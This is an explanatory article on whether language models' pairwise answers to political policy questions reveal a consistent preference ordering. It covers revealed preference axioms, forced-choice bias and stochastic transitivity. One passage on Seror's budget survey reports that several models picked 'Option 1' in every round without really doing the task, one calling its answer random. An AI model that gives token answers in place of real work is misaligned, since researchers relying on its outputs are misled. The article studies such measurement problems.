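# Can consistent political preferences be recovered from a language model's pairwise answers?

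## From pairwise answers to a preference: the basic idea

Many people now put political questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since at least 2022, researchers have tried to measure whether the answers favour one side. One method comes from economics. The researcher describes two policies and has the model pick one, many times over, then does the same for other pairs. The researcher then checks whether the picks fit a single ranking from most to least preferred. Revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers preferences from choices, gives the conditions under which such a ranking exists. Researchers disagree about whether a model's answers meet those conditions, and about what a ranking would prove if they did.

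### How a model comes to answer "A" or "B"

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Vassar College's *Large Language Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes this as generating text by sampling possible next words. Because of the sampling, asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

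Temperature, a setting the user chooses, controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 70% and "B" 30% at temperature 1. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so the split narrows to about 60–40 at temperature 2 and widens to about 84–16 at 0.5. At 0 the software always takes the likelier token, although commercial services still do not return identical answers every time, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. For a one-token answer, temperature therefore never changes which option is more likely, but it changes how lopsided the recorded answers are. A researcher who works at temperature 0 will see nearly unanimous answers even where the model's probabilities are nearly even.

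A forced-choice prompt asks the model to choose between two options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, and told them to reply with only the letter. Because a model may favour whichever outcome comes first, they asked again with the outcomes swapped and pooled the counts from both orders. The share of trials in which the model picks one outcome over the other is the choice probability, written p(A over B).

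Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, get this number without repeated trials by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token of its answer. That token comes before any reasoning, and they acknowledge that treating its probability as a preference is an assumption. In the main experiments of *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead let each model reason for up to 768 tokens before it chose a letter. The two procedures can give different results for the same model and the same pair, so a choice probability depends on the procedure as well as the model.

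### Reading an ordering from a table

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between each pair of four policies: a carbon tax, a wealth tax, school vouchers and more border enforcement. The researcher presents each of the six pairs 100 times, 50 times in each order, and gets the following hypothetical results.

| Pair (X against Y) | X wins with X in first place (of 50) | X wins with X in second place (of 50) | p(X over Y) |
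|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax against wealth tax | 36 | 26 | 0.62 |
| Carbon tax against school vouchers | 43 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Carbon tax against border enforcement | 46 | 44 | 0.90 |
| Wealth tax against school vouchers | 39 | 31 | 0.70 |
| Wealth tax against border enforcement | 44 | 40 | 0.84 |
| School vouchers against border enforcement | 37 | 29 | 0.66 |

The carbon tax wins a majority against all three rivals, the wealth tax against two, school vouchers against one and border enforcement against none. The majorities therefore give one ordering: carbon tax, wealth tax, school vouchers, border enforcement. The model also picks every policy more often when it is listed first than when it is listed second, which is why the researcher asks in both orders. Some of the figures are imprecise even with 100 trials, where 0.62 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. With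 20 trials the margin would be about 21 points, and the researcher could not distinguish the carbon tax's lead over the wealth tax from chance.

### What the representation theorem gives

The step from majorities to a utility scale rests on a short theorem. Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as preferred as y". The relation is complete if for any two options x ≽ y or y ≽ x holds, or both do, in which case the chooser is indifferent. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* states the result for a finite set of options: numbers U exist such that

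x ≽ y if and only if U(x) ≥ U(y)

exactly when the relation is complete and transitive.

A relation that matches a list of numbers must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove the converse by building the numbers from the bottom up. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite set has at least one option that every other option matches or beats. That option gets the number 1 and is removed, the option now at the bottom gets 2, and so on until none are left. In the example, border enforcement gets 1, school vouchers 2, the wealth tax 3 and the carbon tax 4. Suppose the model had instead picked the carbon tax over the wealth tax, the wealth tax over vouchers and vouchers over the carbon tax. The procedure would fail once border enforcement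 was removed, because each of the three remaining policies would beat another and none would be at the bottom. No other method could assign numbers that match those answers, because the carbon tax's number would have to be larger than itself.

The numbers show only the order of the options. The MIT notes build them differently, by counting how many options each one matches or beats, itself included. For the four policies this also gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. But if the model were indifferent between the two taxes, the MIT count would be 4, 4, 2 and 1, while Osborne and Rubinstein's method would give 3, 3, 2 and 1. Both lists are correct, and so is 100, 100, 2 and −50, because any transformation that keeps the order yields an equally good scale. Such a scale therefore can't show that a model likes the carbon tax twice as much as vouchers. To get distances, a researcher has to use the choice probabilities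 and add an assumption about the noise in them, as Mazeika and colleagues do when they fit a single utility scale. The scale also has no natural zero, so a model could rank the carbon tax first and still reject all four policies if asked.

An ordering of four policies is also weak evidence, because random answers often produce one. Six pairs with two possible winners each allow 64 patterns of answers, and 24 of them are orderings, so random answers would be perfectly transitive 37.5% of the time. With nine options there are 36 pairs, and the chance falls to about one in 190,000. Few people are fully consistent over that many pairs, however. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online questionnaire that asked roughly 1,300 people for all 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Only 15% avoided every violation of transitivity, and the median respondent had six inconsistent triples out of 84.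 Some of the violations arose because the questionnaire described one package twice, with its features in a different order. A few cycles in a model's answers therefore don't prove that it lacks an ordering, at least by the standard that people meet.

### Preference in the as-if sense

Economists mean different things by "preference". Osborne and Rubinstein regard it as a description of a person's mental attitude. In the MIT notes, a preference relation represents the choices of someone who chooses as if aiming for the best available option. Philosophers still argue over which notion economics uses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

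Researchers can study a language model's preferences without settling what produces them. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) say a model has preferences only in the sense that it behaves as if orderings had generated its choices. They make no claim about the mechanism. In this sense, "the model prefers a carbon tax to school vouchers" describes a regularity in its answers and implies nothing about experience, desire or conviction. The answers are stated preferences about hypothetical cases, so they don't settle how the model would act when facing a real decision.

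### From questionnaires to pairs

Researchers first gave chatbots the political tests that people take online. In the best-known study of this kind, *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, for a total of 2,640 completed tests between December 2023 and January 2024. Each prompt contained one test question, the permitted answers and a varying phrase that pushed the model to choose among them. A second model matched each reply to a permitted answer. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. On the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one, where negative scores mean left and libertarian respectively. The Nolan Test, however, classed most of the same models as centrists, and Rozado had no explanation for the difference.

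Rozado also tested five base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. They scored near the centre, almost exactly where random answers would land, and their replies were often incoherent. Rozado cautioned more generally that a central score can come from a respondent with moderate views on most questions, or from one whose answers scatter to both sides and cancel out.

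Questionnaires have largely continued to show models leaning left. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and found all of them in a narrow region left of the parliamentary centre. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) places the larger models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. Other kinds of test give more mixed results. The Washington Post asked chatbots about controversial political matters, and according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning answers in 43% of cases and presented both sides in the other 57%. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models produced about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political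 issues, and only Grok was far from the middle.

Questionnaire scores moved when researchers changed the wording or the answer format. Trhlik and colleagues give two reasons why pairwise choice might do better. First, models struggle to use a rating scale consistently, so "agree" and "strongly agree" may not mean the same thing from one question to the next, whereas a choice between two options needs no scale. Second, a pair has only two possible orders, so a researcher can ask in both and see how much the order matters. The first reason is an old one in psychology. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) cites Louis Thurstone's 1927 work for the finding that people compare two things more easily and more reliably than they rate one.

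Early results with language models were encouraging. Trhlik and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4o-mini received 20.3 million pairwise questions about places and answered consistently in 97% of repeated queries with the order reversed. But Thurstone's evidence concerned people, and what makes a judgement easy for a person may not make it stable in a language model. Another drawback is that pairwise answers show only what a model ranks above or below a wealth tax, whereas a questionnaire shows whether the model supports or opposes one.

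### Three hypotheses

Researchers have offered three explanations for a table like the one above. The simplest is that the model has one stable ordering and departs from it at random. In that case, the model ranks the carbon tax above the wealth tax, the 38 contrary answers are random errors, and the ordering should stay the same when the wording, option order or surrounding task changes. Wasson and colleagues test this explanation by checking whether one fixed order matches at least half of the choices on every pair or, more strictly, at least nine tenths. The example easily passes the first test but fails the second, because only the pair of the carbon tax and border enforcement reaches nine tenths.

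The model may instead have several orderings, or a different one for each context. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model answers as if it drew one of several consistent rankings on each occasion. They find this plausible because millions of authors with incompatible values wrote the training text. Such a mixture can produce a cycle although none of its parts contains one. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

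- carbon tax, wealth tax, vouchers
- wealth tax, vouchers, carbon tax
- vouchers, carbon tax, wealth tax

The carbon tax then beats the wealth tax, the wealth tax beats vouchers, and vouchers beat the carbon tax, each in two trials out of three. Trhlik and colleagues argue that context selects the ordering, so that a model ranks the options differently when writing a news article than when writing a Reddit post. The table cannot show whether there is one ordering or several, because a mixture of strict rankings could generate the same six probabilities, with the carbon tax above the wealth tax in 62% of the draws.

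The last possibility is that the model has no ordering of policies, only habits of response. Barmettler asked models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, and Grok voted yes on three. It rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote, which looks like a habit of saying no rather than a political position. In a pairwise test, the corresponding habit is to pick whichever option comes first. A model that always did so would score 50 out of 50 in one column of the table and 0 out of 50 in the next. Its choice probability would be 0.50 in every row, so anyone who looked only at the last column would think the model was indifferent among all four policies.

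Other habits are harder to detect because they can satisfy the theorem's conditions. For example, if a model always picks the option with the longer description, its choices are complete and transitive because lengths can be ranked. A utility scale fits those choices without error, but it measures description length, not policy preferences. To detect the habit, the researcher would have to rewrite the four descriptions at different lengths and ask all six questions again.

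## Which revealed preference axioms pairwise answers can test

Economists developed the revealed preference axioms for shoppers with a budget and for people who choose from menus of any length. A pairwise test shows the model only two options at a time, so its answers cannot violate several of the axioms. The main axiom they can still violate is the ban on cycles.

### The axioms, with policies as the options

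All of the axioms treat picking x from a menu that also contains y as revealing a preference for x over y. Paul Samuelson's weak axiom (1938) rules out direct reversals, so a chooser who picks x when y is available must not pick y from another menu that contains x. A model violates this axiom if it picks the carbon tax from a list of carbon tax, wealth tax and school vouchers but picks the wealth tax from a list of carbon tax, wealth tax and border enforcement.

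Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom (1950) also rules out reversals that run through a chain of choices. The cycle from the previous section (carbon tax over wealth tax, wealth tax over vouchers, vouchers over carbon tax) satisfies the weak axiom because no two of its choices directly contradict each other, but the three together violate the strong axiom.

Hal Varian formulated the generalized axiom in 1982, building on work Sydney Afriat published in 1967. It resembles the strong axiom but allows ties, so choices may form a cycle as long as none of them reveals a strict preference. Suppose a model has a fixed transport budget and must choose between a rail plan and a bus plan that would each use all of it. If the model picks rail one day and buses the next, its choices violate the strong axiom but not the generalized one, because they are consistent with ranking the plans equally.

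Amartya Sen's conditions compare choices from a menu with choices from part of that menu. Under the contraction condition, a model that picks the carbon tax from all four policies must also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. Under the expansion condition, which concerns ties, a model that accepts both the carbon tax and the wealth tax when those are the only options must accept both or neither when vouchers are added.

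Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the broader principle that the choice between two options should not depend on which other options are available. Duncan Luce gave it an exact form for choice probabilities. If a model is twice as likely to pick the carbon tax as the wealth tax, it must remain twice as likely after someone adds vouchers as an option.

### What is left when every menu has two options

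Four policies make eleven menus with at least two options: six pairs, four triples and the full list. A pairwise test uses only the six pairs.

A model violates the weak axiom if it chooses the carbon tax from one menu and the wealth tax from another when both menus contain both policies. In pairwise questions, only one menu contains both, so the model can violate the axiom only by answering the same question differently when asked again. A researcher therefore can't find a violation by asking about each pair once, but will nearly always find one by asking 100 times. In the earlier example, the model picked the carbon tax over the wealth tax in 62 trials and the wealth tax in the other 38. Researchers usually take the majority answer for each pair, but a pair can have only one majority winner, so the weak axiom then holds whatever the model answers.

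For pairwise answers, the strong axiom requires only that the preferences contain no cycles. If the model has answered every pair, the researcher needs to check only cycles of three, because any longer cycle implies one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If A also beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle of three. If C beats A instead, then A, B and C do. The same reasoning applies to longer cycles.

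Pairwise answers cannot test the remaining conditions. The contraction condition cannot fail, because removing an option from a pair leaves only one to choose. The expansion condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives both require a menu of at least three options. A model could therefore choose the carbon tax over the wealth tax and the wealth tax over vouchers in every pairwise trial, yet pick vouchers when it sees all three.

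Language models seem to have more trouble with longer menus. Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tested four small open models on film recommendations. The models violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases and Sen's expansion condition in 4–6%, but they violated independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30–59% and Sen's contraction condition in 37–65%. Some dependence on the menu can be reasonable, as a later section explains. Still, good pairwise results give little assurance about what a model will recommend when asked to choose among five tax plans.

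### Why the generalized axiom needs prices

When a model picks the carbon tax over the wealth tax, the answer does not show whether the model prefers it or regards the two as tied. In a shopper's choices, prices can rule out a tie. A shopper who rejects a cheaper basket could have bought it and added something to it. As long as more is better, the shopper must strictly prefer the chosen basket to the cheaper one.

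Suppose a model has to spend 12 billion on rail lines and hospitals. When a rail line costs 1 billion and a hospital 2 billion, it picks two rail lines and five hospitals. When the prices are swapped, it picks five rail lines and two hospitals. Both times it spends the full 12 billion, although the other bundle would have cost only 9 billion. Its choices therefore reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates the generalized axiom.

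Afriat's theorem connects the axiom to a utility function. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states it for choices of bundles x at prices p, with t and s standing for any two occasions. The choices satisfy the generalized axiom exactly when the researcher can find a number u for each occasion, and a positive number λ for each, such that

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × [cost of x(s) at prices p(t) − cost of x(t) at prices p(t)]

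for every pair of occasions. That in turn is possible exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all the choices. In the rail and hospital example, the inequalities require u(2) − u(1) to be at most −3λ(1), and u(1) − u(2) to be at most −3λ(2). Each bundle would have to be worth less than the other, so no utility function fits.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such violations are. The researcher shrinks every budget by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. Here the budgets must shrink from 12 billion to 9 billion, so the index is 0.75. A score of 1 normally means there is no violation, but Andrews notes that one can still exist when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one.

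Policies and moral positions have no prices, and more agreement with a statement is not better in the way that more hospitals are. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, handled both problems with an artificial budget. The model answered five statements on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), on questions such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to restrict individual autonomy for the good of society. In each round it chose one complete set of five answers from a list of 100. Every set used the full budget of 12 points, with points on one statement counted double. If the first statement counted double, the answers 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 would both total 12. To move from the first set to the second, and so agree two points more with the first statement, the model had to give up four points of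 agreement on the others.

Seror counted points from different corners of the answer space across rounds, so the model sometimes had to trade agreement with one statement against disagreement with another. Combining 32 corners with five sets of prices gave 160 rounds. In one further round, the model answered without a budget. Seror then chose the corners so that these free answers always lay beyond the budget, which replaces the assumption that more is better.

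Seror ran the survey on 39 models in October 2024. None fully satisfied the generalized axiom, so Seror compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 data sets generated by choosing at random from the same lists. Two models, versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored higher than 99% of the random data sets. Five more beat 95%, and another two beat 90%. The other 30 could not be distinguished from random choice even at the most lenient threshold, 90%. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have beaten 95%, so seven is more than chance would explain, though still a small minority of the models.

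The standard was also low, since one of the seven had an index of only 0.333, and its budgets had to shrink by two thirds before the contradictions disappeared. Seror regards the scores as lower bounds, because the list of 100 sets may have left out the one that a consistent model would have chosen. Some models did not really do the task. Several picked "Option 1" in every budgeted round, and a Mistral model added that its answer was "just a random selection".

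Seror also estimated an ideal answer to each statement for the seven models, and these fell between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. These estimates don't necessarily show moderation, because random choices from menus spread over all the corners would also average out near the middle. Seror warns that the estimates have limited validity because the models violate the axiom. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the seven, had answered 0 to all five statements when it was free to choose.

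### How forced choice manufactures completeness

Forced choice cannot test completeness, because the prompt guarantees it. Mazeika and colleagues told models to reply with only "A" or "B", so every pair yields a winner or a measured tie, whether or not the model had any ranking. Danan, in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if the researcher assumes completeness, since someone who cannot decide still has to pick something.

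Even lopsided answers can come from a choice between incomparable options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes people as making such choices in two stages. They discard whatever is clearly worse, then choose among the rest by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. In the paper's mathematical model, a chooser torn between two goals draws a weight for each goal from a narrow distribution. Because the weights hardly vary, the chooser usually picks the same option, and the answers look like a firm preference. An economist could count a stable secondary criterion as a preference in the as-if sense, which is fine for predicting more forced answers. The difference between such a criterion and a firm preference appears once the prompt allows some other reply.

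Language models can fill gaps in a person's stated preferences with rules of their own. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking did not settle the question, all four models, including GPT-5.2, almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. This rule produces complete and transitive answers, so they would pass any pairwise test. The models were reasoning about someone else's preferences, but a model that must choose between a carbon tax and a wealth tax could use a similar shortcut.

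Many models decline to choose when the format allows it. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and accepted "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers. The models gave one of these two answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that models value lives in some countries above lives in others. It also found a hierarchy of countries when models answered on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but the scores were more uniform on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

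These results don't prove that the neutral answers are the true ones, because a model can choose an extra option just because it is offered. When Hosseini and colleagues added "there is not enough information to decide" to their questions about partly specified rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at identifying cases with no answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose the new option even where an answer followed from the ranking. Answering "depends" may also be a trained habit of caution about sensitive subjects.

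Experiments with people show that forced choice causes problems even when the options are ordinary goods. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, made some participants choose and let others pay a small amount to defer. According to the paper's supplement, 56% of the forced group never violated the weak axiom, compared with 72% of the group that could defer. Part of this gap may arise simply because deferring leaves fewer choices that can contradict one another. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people pick more than one option from menus of gift cards, and they picked both options in 16% of the two-option menus.

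Gerasimou also shows that a vote can give a misleading result when it hides ties. Anna would rather her community plant trees than build a playground, while Basel and Cora like both options equally. If everyone must pick one, Basel and Cora may both pick the playground, which then wins two to one although nobody prefers it. Counting a model's forced answers to many policy questions carries the same risk, because weak or absent preferences count as much as strong ones.

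Refusals lose information in a similar way. Researchers often repeat the question and, if the model still refuses, leave the pair blank, as Seror did after three attempts. Blank pairs make a model look more consistent, since a triple with a missing answer can't form a cycle. They also leave the ordering undetermined. Suppose a model prefers the carbon tax to the wealth tax and vouchers to border enforcement, and refuses the other four comparisons. Six orderings fit those two answers, three with the carbon tax first and three with vouchers first. A statistical program will still return a single ranking if asked, but that ranking will depend more on the program's assumptions than on the model's answers. A researcher can avoid this by recording ties, "depends" and refusals separately and reporting how often each occurred.

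### The small-improvement test

A model's answers can split evenly between two options because it ranks them as equally good or because it has no ranking of them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the small-improvement test, which philosophers use to tell these cases apart. Suppose A+ is a slightly better version of A. If A and B are equally good, then by transitivity A+ must be better than B. If the chooser still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B were unranked rather than equally good.

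Wang's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. A slightly greater chance of being useful in the war would not have settled his choice. For policies, A could be a carbon tax, B a wealth tax and A+ the same carbon tax with half the administrative cost. Suppose a model splits evenly between A and B but picks A+ over A in 96% of trials. In the simplest random utility models, choice probabilities depend only on the difference in utility, and the even split implies that A and B have the same utility. A+ should therefore also beat B in 96% of trials. If the model still splits evenly between A+ and B, its even split between A and B does not reflect equal utility.

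Several other things could produce the same result. A+ and A differ in only one respect, so even a trivial advantage decides between them, but the same advantage may be too small to detect when the alternative is a wealth tax. The researcher therefore needs to increase the improvement in steps and ask many times. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% requires nearly 400 trials for each pair, and a rise to 55% requires nearly 1,600. An even split may also come from the first-option habit described earlier, or the model may lack information. "A wealth tax" leaves out the rate, the threshold and the use of the money, and a fuller description might settle the choice. Wang argues that some choices would remain hard even with all the facts, but a researcher has to supply the facts before concluding that a choice is one of these.

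Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a related test on language models, checking whether improving an option ever makes it win less often. A win rate that stays the same after the improvement would be a sign of a missing ranking. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that a weakened version of the weak axiom can distinguish indifference from indecisiveness using choices alone. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies their method to choices that vary at random, as a language model's do.

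### How easily random answers pass

A test of transitivity is informative only if a model without an ordering would probably fail it. With n policies, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs and 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of answers. Of these patterns, n! are orderings, so the chance that coin-flip answers are fully transitive is n!/2^(n(n−1)/2).

| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Orderings | Chance that random answers are transitive |
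|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

A researcher needs at least six policies before fully transitive answers count as evidence against random answering at the usual 5% level. Many researchers instead report the share of transitive triples. Random answers make three in four triples transitive on average, so a score of 80% is close to chance.

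A model without an ordering can also answer by position instead of at random. Suppose a researcher lists the policies and always shows the one higher on the list as option A. A model that always replies "A" will then reproduce the list as a perfectly consistent ordering, however long it is. Comparing the results with the table won't detect this, but showing each pair in both orders will.

For more complicated menus, researchers use simulation to estimate the chance that random choices pass. Gerasimou generated 10,000 artificial participants who chose at random from the same 50 menus as the real participants, and counted how many choices had to be removed before the rest fitted a utility function. The most consistent artificial participant needed 25 removals, while the median person needed 10.5, so the test could distinguish people from random choosers. Simpler designs may be less demanding.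 Andrews describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index, better than human participants. Andrews accepts that the test was strong enough for its purpose, but expects more violations with more goods and budgets.

### Scorecards for economic choices, and what a pass certifies

The most detailed results of 2026 concern investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster corrected for option order when they tested monotonicity, transitivity and independence.

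| Property | What Buchanan and Foster checked | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Whether the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Whether the third answer agrees with a chain formed by two others | 0.957 to 1.000 for eleven; 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| "Completeness" | How much probability falls on the permitted letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
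| Reflexivity | Whether two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether the odds between two portfolios survive the addition of a third that is worse than both | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Random answers would score about 0.5 on this version of transitivity, because Buchanan and Foster scored a triple only when two of its answers already formed a chain. Even the lowest score is well above 0.5. But portfolios are an easier case than policies such as a carbon tax or a wealth tax, which don't come with numbers that describe them completely. Two numbers, return and risk, fully describe each portfolio, and any fixed formula that trades one against the other gives transitive answers.

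The completeness score measures how well a model follows the answer format. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest because it put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the permitted letters, which doesn't show that it had trouble ranking the portfolios. A model that always answers with a valid letter scores 1.000 even if it has no ranking.

The reflexivity scores show strong position bias. Given the same portfolio twice, nine of the twelve models put on average more than 95% of their probability on one letter. Six of the seven open-weight models favoured the first option, and the seventh, Gemma 4, scored 0.000, which isn't neutral either. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the investor receives the same portfolio either way. It matters more with policies, because two different proposals can be nearly tied, and their order may then decide the answer.

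An independence score of 0.5 for a single comparison means that the useless third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference stayed fairly stable but its strength changed. A fitted utility scale infers strength of preference from choice probabilities, so this instability affects the distances between options on the scale more than their ranks.

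Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested completeness, transitivity and two axioms about gambles, and found that models satisfied these axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. A researcher who requires a model to answer immediately with a letter may therefore find more inconsistency than users of a reasoning model would encounter.

Andrews explains that when a model gets a perfect score on such a test, no further analysis of the same choices can show that no utility function fits them. Under Afriat's theorem, such a function exists if and only if the choices satisfy the axiom. The theorem from the previous section gives the same guarantee for a full set of pairwise answers without a cycle. New data can still overturn the result, since a model that passes on pairs may fail when the researcher adds a menu of three options.

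Passing also doesn't show what the model is maximising. Many utility functions usually fit the same budget data, while a full set of pairwise answers fixes the model's ranking, but any ranking can pass. A model that always picks the more left-wing policy passes, and so does one that always picks the more right-wing policy. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model can have terrible objectives.

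The guarantee also assumes that all the answers come from one decision-maker. Answers from a mix of roles may contain cycles even if each role is consistent, as with the mixture of three rankings in the previous section. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, but counting contradictions between different wordings of the same question as real violations.

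## Intransitive answers: noise, several orderings or no ordering

A cycle shows that no utility scale fits a set of answers exactly, but it doesn't show why. A model with one ordering can produce a cycle by chance. A model that draws on several orderings, or has none, can produce the same cycle every time a researcher repeats the test. Researchers can often distinguish these cases by looking at choice probabilities, but usually not by counting cycles alone.

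### Counting cycles

Ten policies form 45 pairs and 120 triples. If the model answers by coin flip, the majority winners of the pairs will make a quarter of the triples, or 30, cyclic on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.7.

A researcher can count the cycles from the number of wins each policy has, without inspecting every triple. Each triple without a cycle contains exactly one policy that beats the other two. A policy with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so adding this quantity over all policies gives the number of triples without a cycle. Suppose the ten policies have 9, 8, 7, 5, 5, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The total is 119, and ten policies form 120 triples, so there is one cycle, among the three policies with five wins each.

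In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned the count of cycles into a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. It equals 1 minus the ratio of cycles to the maximum possible number, which is (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even number of options n and (n³ − n)/24 for an odd one. With ten policies, the maximum is 40 cycles and answers chosen by coin flip score 0.25 on average, so a model that scores 0.3 is barely more consistent than chance.

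The coefficient is a poor measure of how far a model is from having an ordering. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) compares two rankings of 102 options, each with a single pair reversed, and one reversal creates one cycle while the other creates 100. If a model's answers follow one ordering of ten policies, except that it picks the last policy over the first, they contain eight cycles and the coefficient is 0.8. If it picks the third over the first instead, they contain one cycle and the coefficient is 0.975. In both cases, changing one answer would restore the ordering.

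The count also gives a 51 to 49 majority the same weight as a 99 to 1 majority. If a model splits evenly on all three pairs of a triple, chance decides the majorities, and a quarter of such triples will be cyclic however often the researcher asks. A model with one ordering and a 10% error rate on every pair will give cyclic answers on 9% of triples if each pair is asked once, but nearly all of these cycles disappear from the majorities after 20 repetitions. The low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found in large models are consistent with one ordering and few errors, but a stable response habit would also produce them.

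### Transitivity for choice probabilities

Economists and psychologists have restated transitivity for choices that vary from trial to trial. Suppose a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Stochastic transitivity then sets a minimum for p(A over C):

- in the weak form, 0.5
- in the moderate form, the smaller of p(A over B) and p(B over C)
- in the strong form, the larger of the two

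Let A be a carbon tax, B a wealth tax and C school vouchers, with p(A over B) = 0.7, p(B over C) = 0.6 and p(A over C) = 0.65. Because 0.65 is above 0.6 but below 0.7, these answers meet the moderate form but fail the strong one. With 100 trials per pair, though, the gap between 0.65 and 0.7 is well within sampling error. In the earlier table of four policies, every triple meets the strong form.

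Apart from exact ties, the weak form requires only that the majorities contain no cycle. He and Natenzon (2023) point out in *Moderate Utility* that it allows p(A over C) = 0.51 even if the other two probabilities are 0.95. They prefer the moderate form. Their version differs from the one above only in borderline cases that could not be identified from any finite data set.

The strong form often fails for the harmless reason that a small improvement to one option may not settle a hard choice. In the small-improvement test, the strong form would require the cheaper carbon tax to beat the wealth tax at least 96% of the time, although the model splits evenly between the wealth tax and the original carbon tax. The statistician L. J. Savage made the same point with a child who can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle doesn't settle the choice, although the child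 immediately picks the bicycle with the bell over the one without.

He and Natenzon collect experiments in which this happens. In one, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. They picked a slightly larger rectangle over one of similar shape 85% of the time, but when the smaller rectangle had the same area and a different shape, they picked the larger one only 67% of the time. Female frogs' choices among three male calls also satisfied the moderate form but not the strong one.

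The moderate form has an exact interpretation. He and Natenzon prove that choice probabilities meet their version of it if and only if they fit the formula

p(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B))

where u is a utility scale, d is a distance that measures how different two options are, and F is an increasing function that is symmetric around one half. Two versions of a carbon tax are close together, so a small difference in utility decides nearly every trial. A carbon tax and school vouchers are far apart, and the same difference in utility barely moves the split. A model can therefore fail the strong form and still have a single utility scale.

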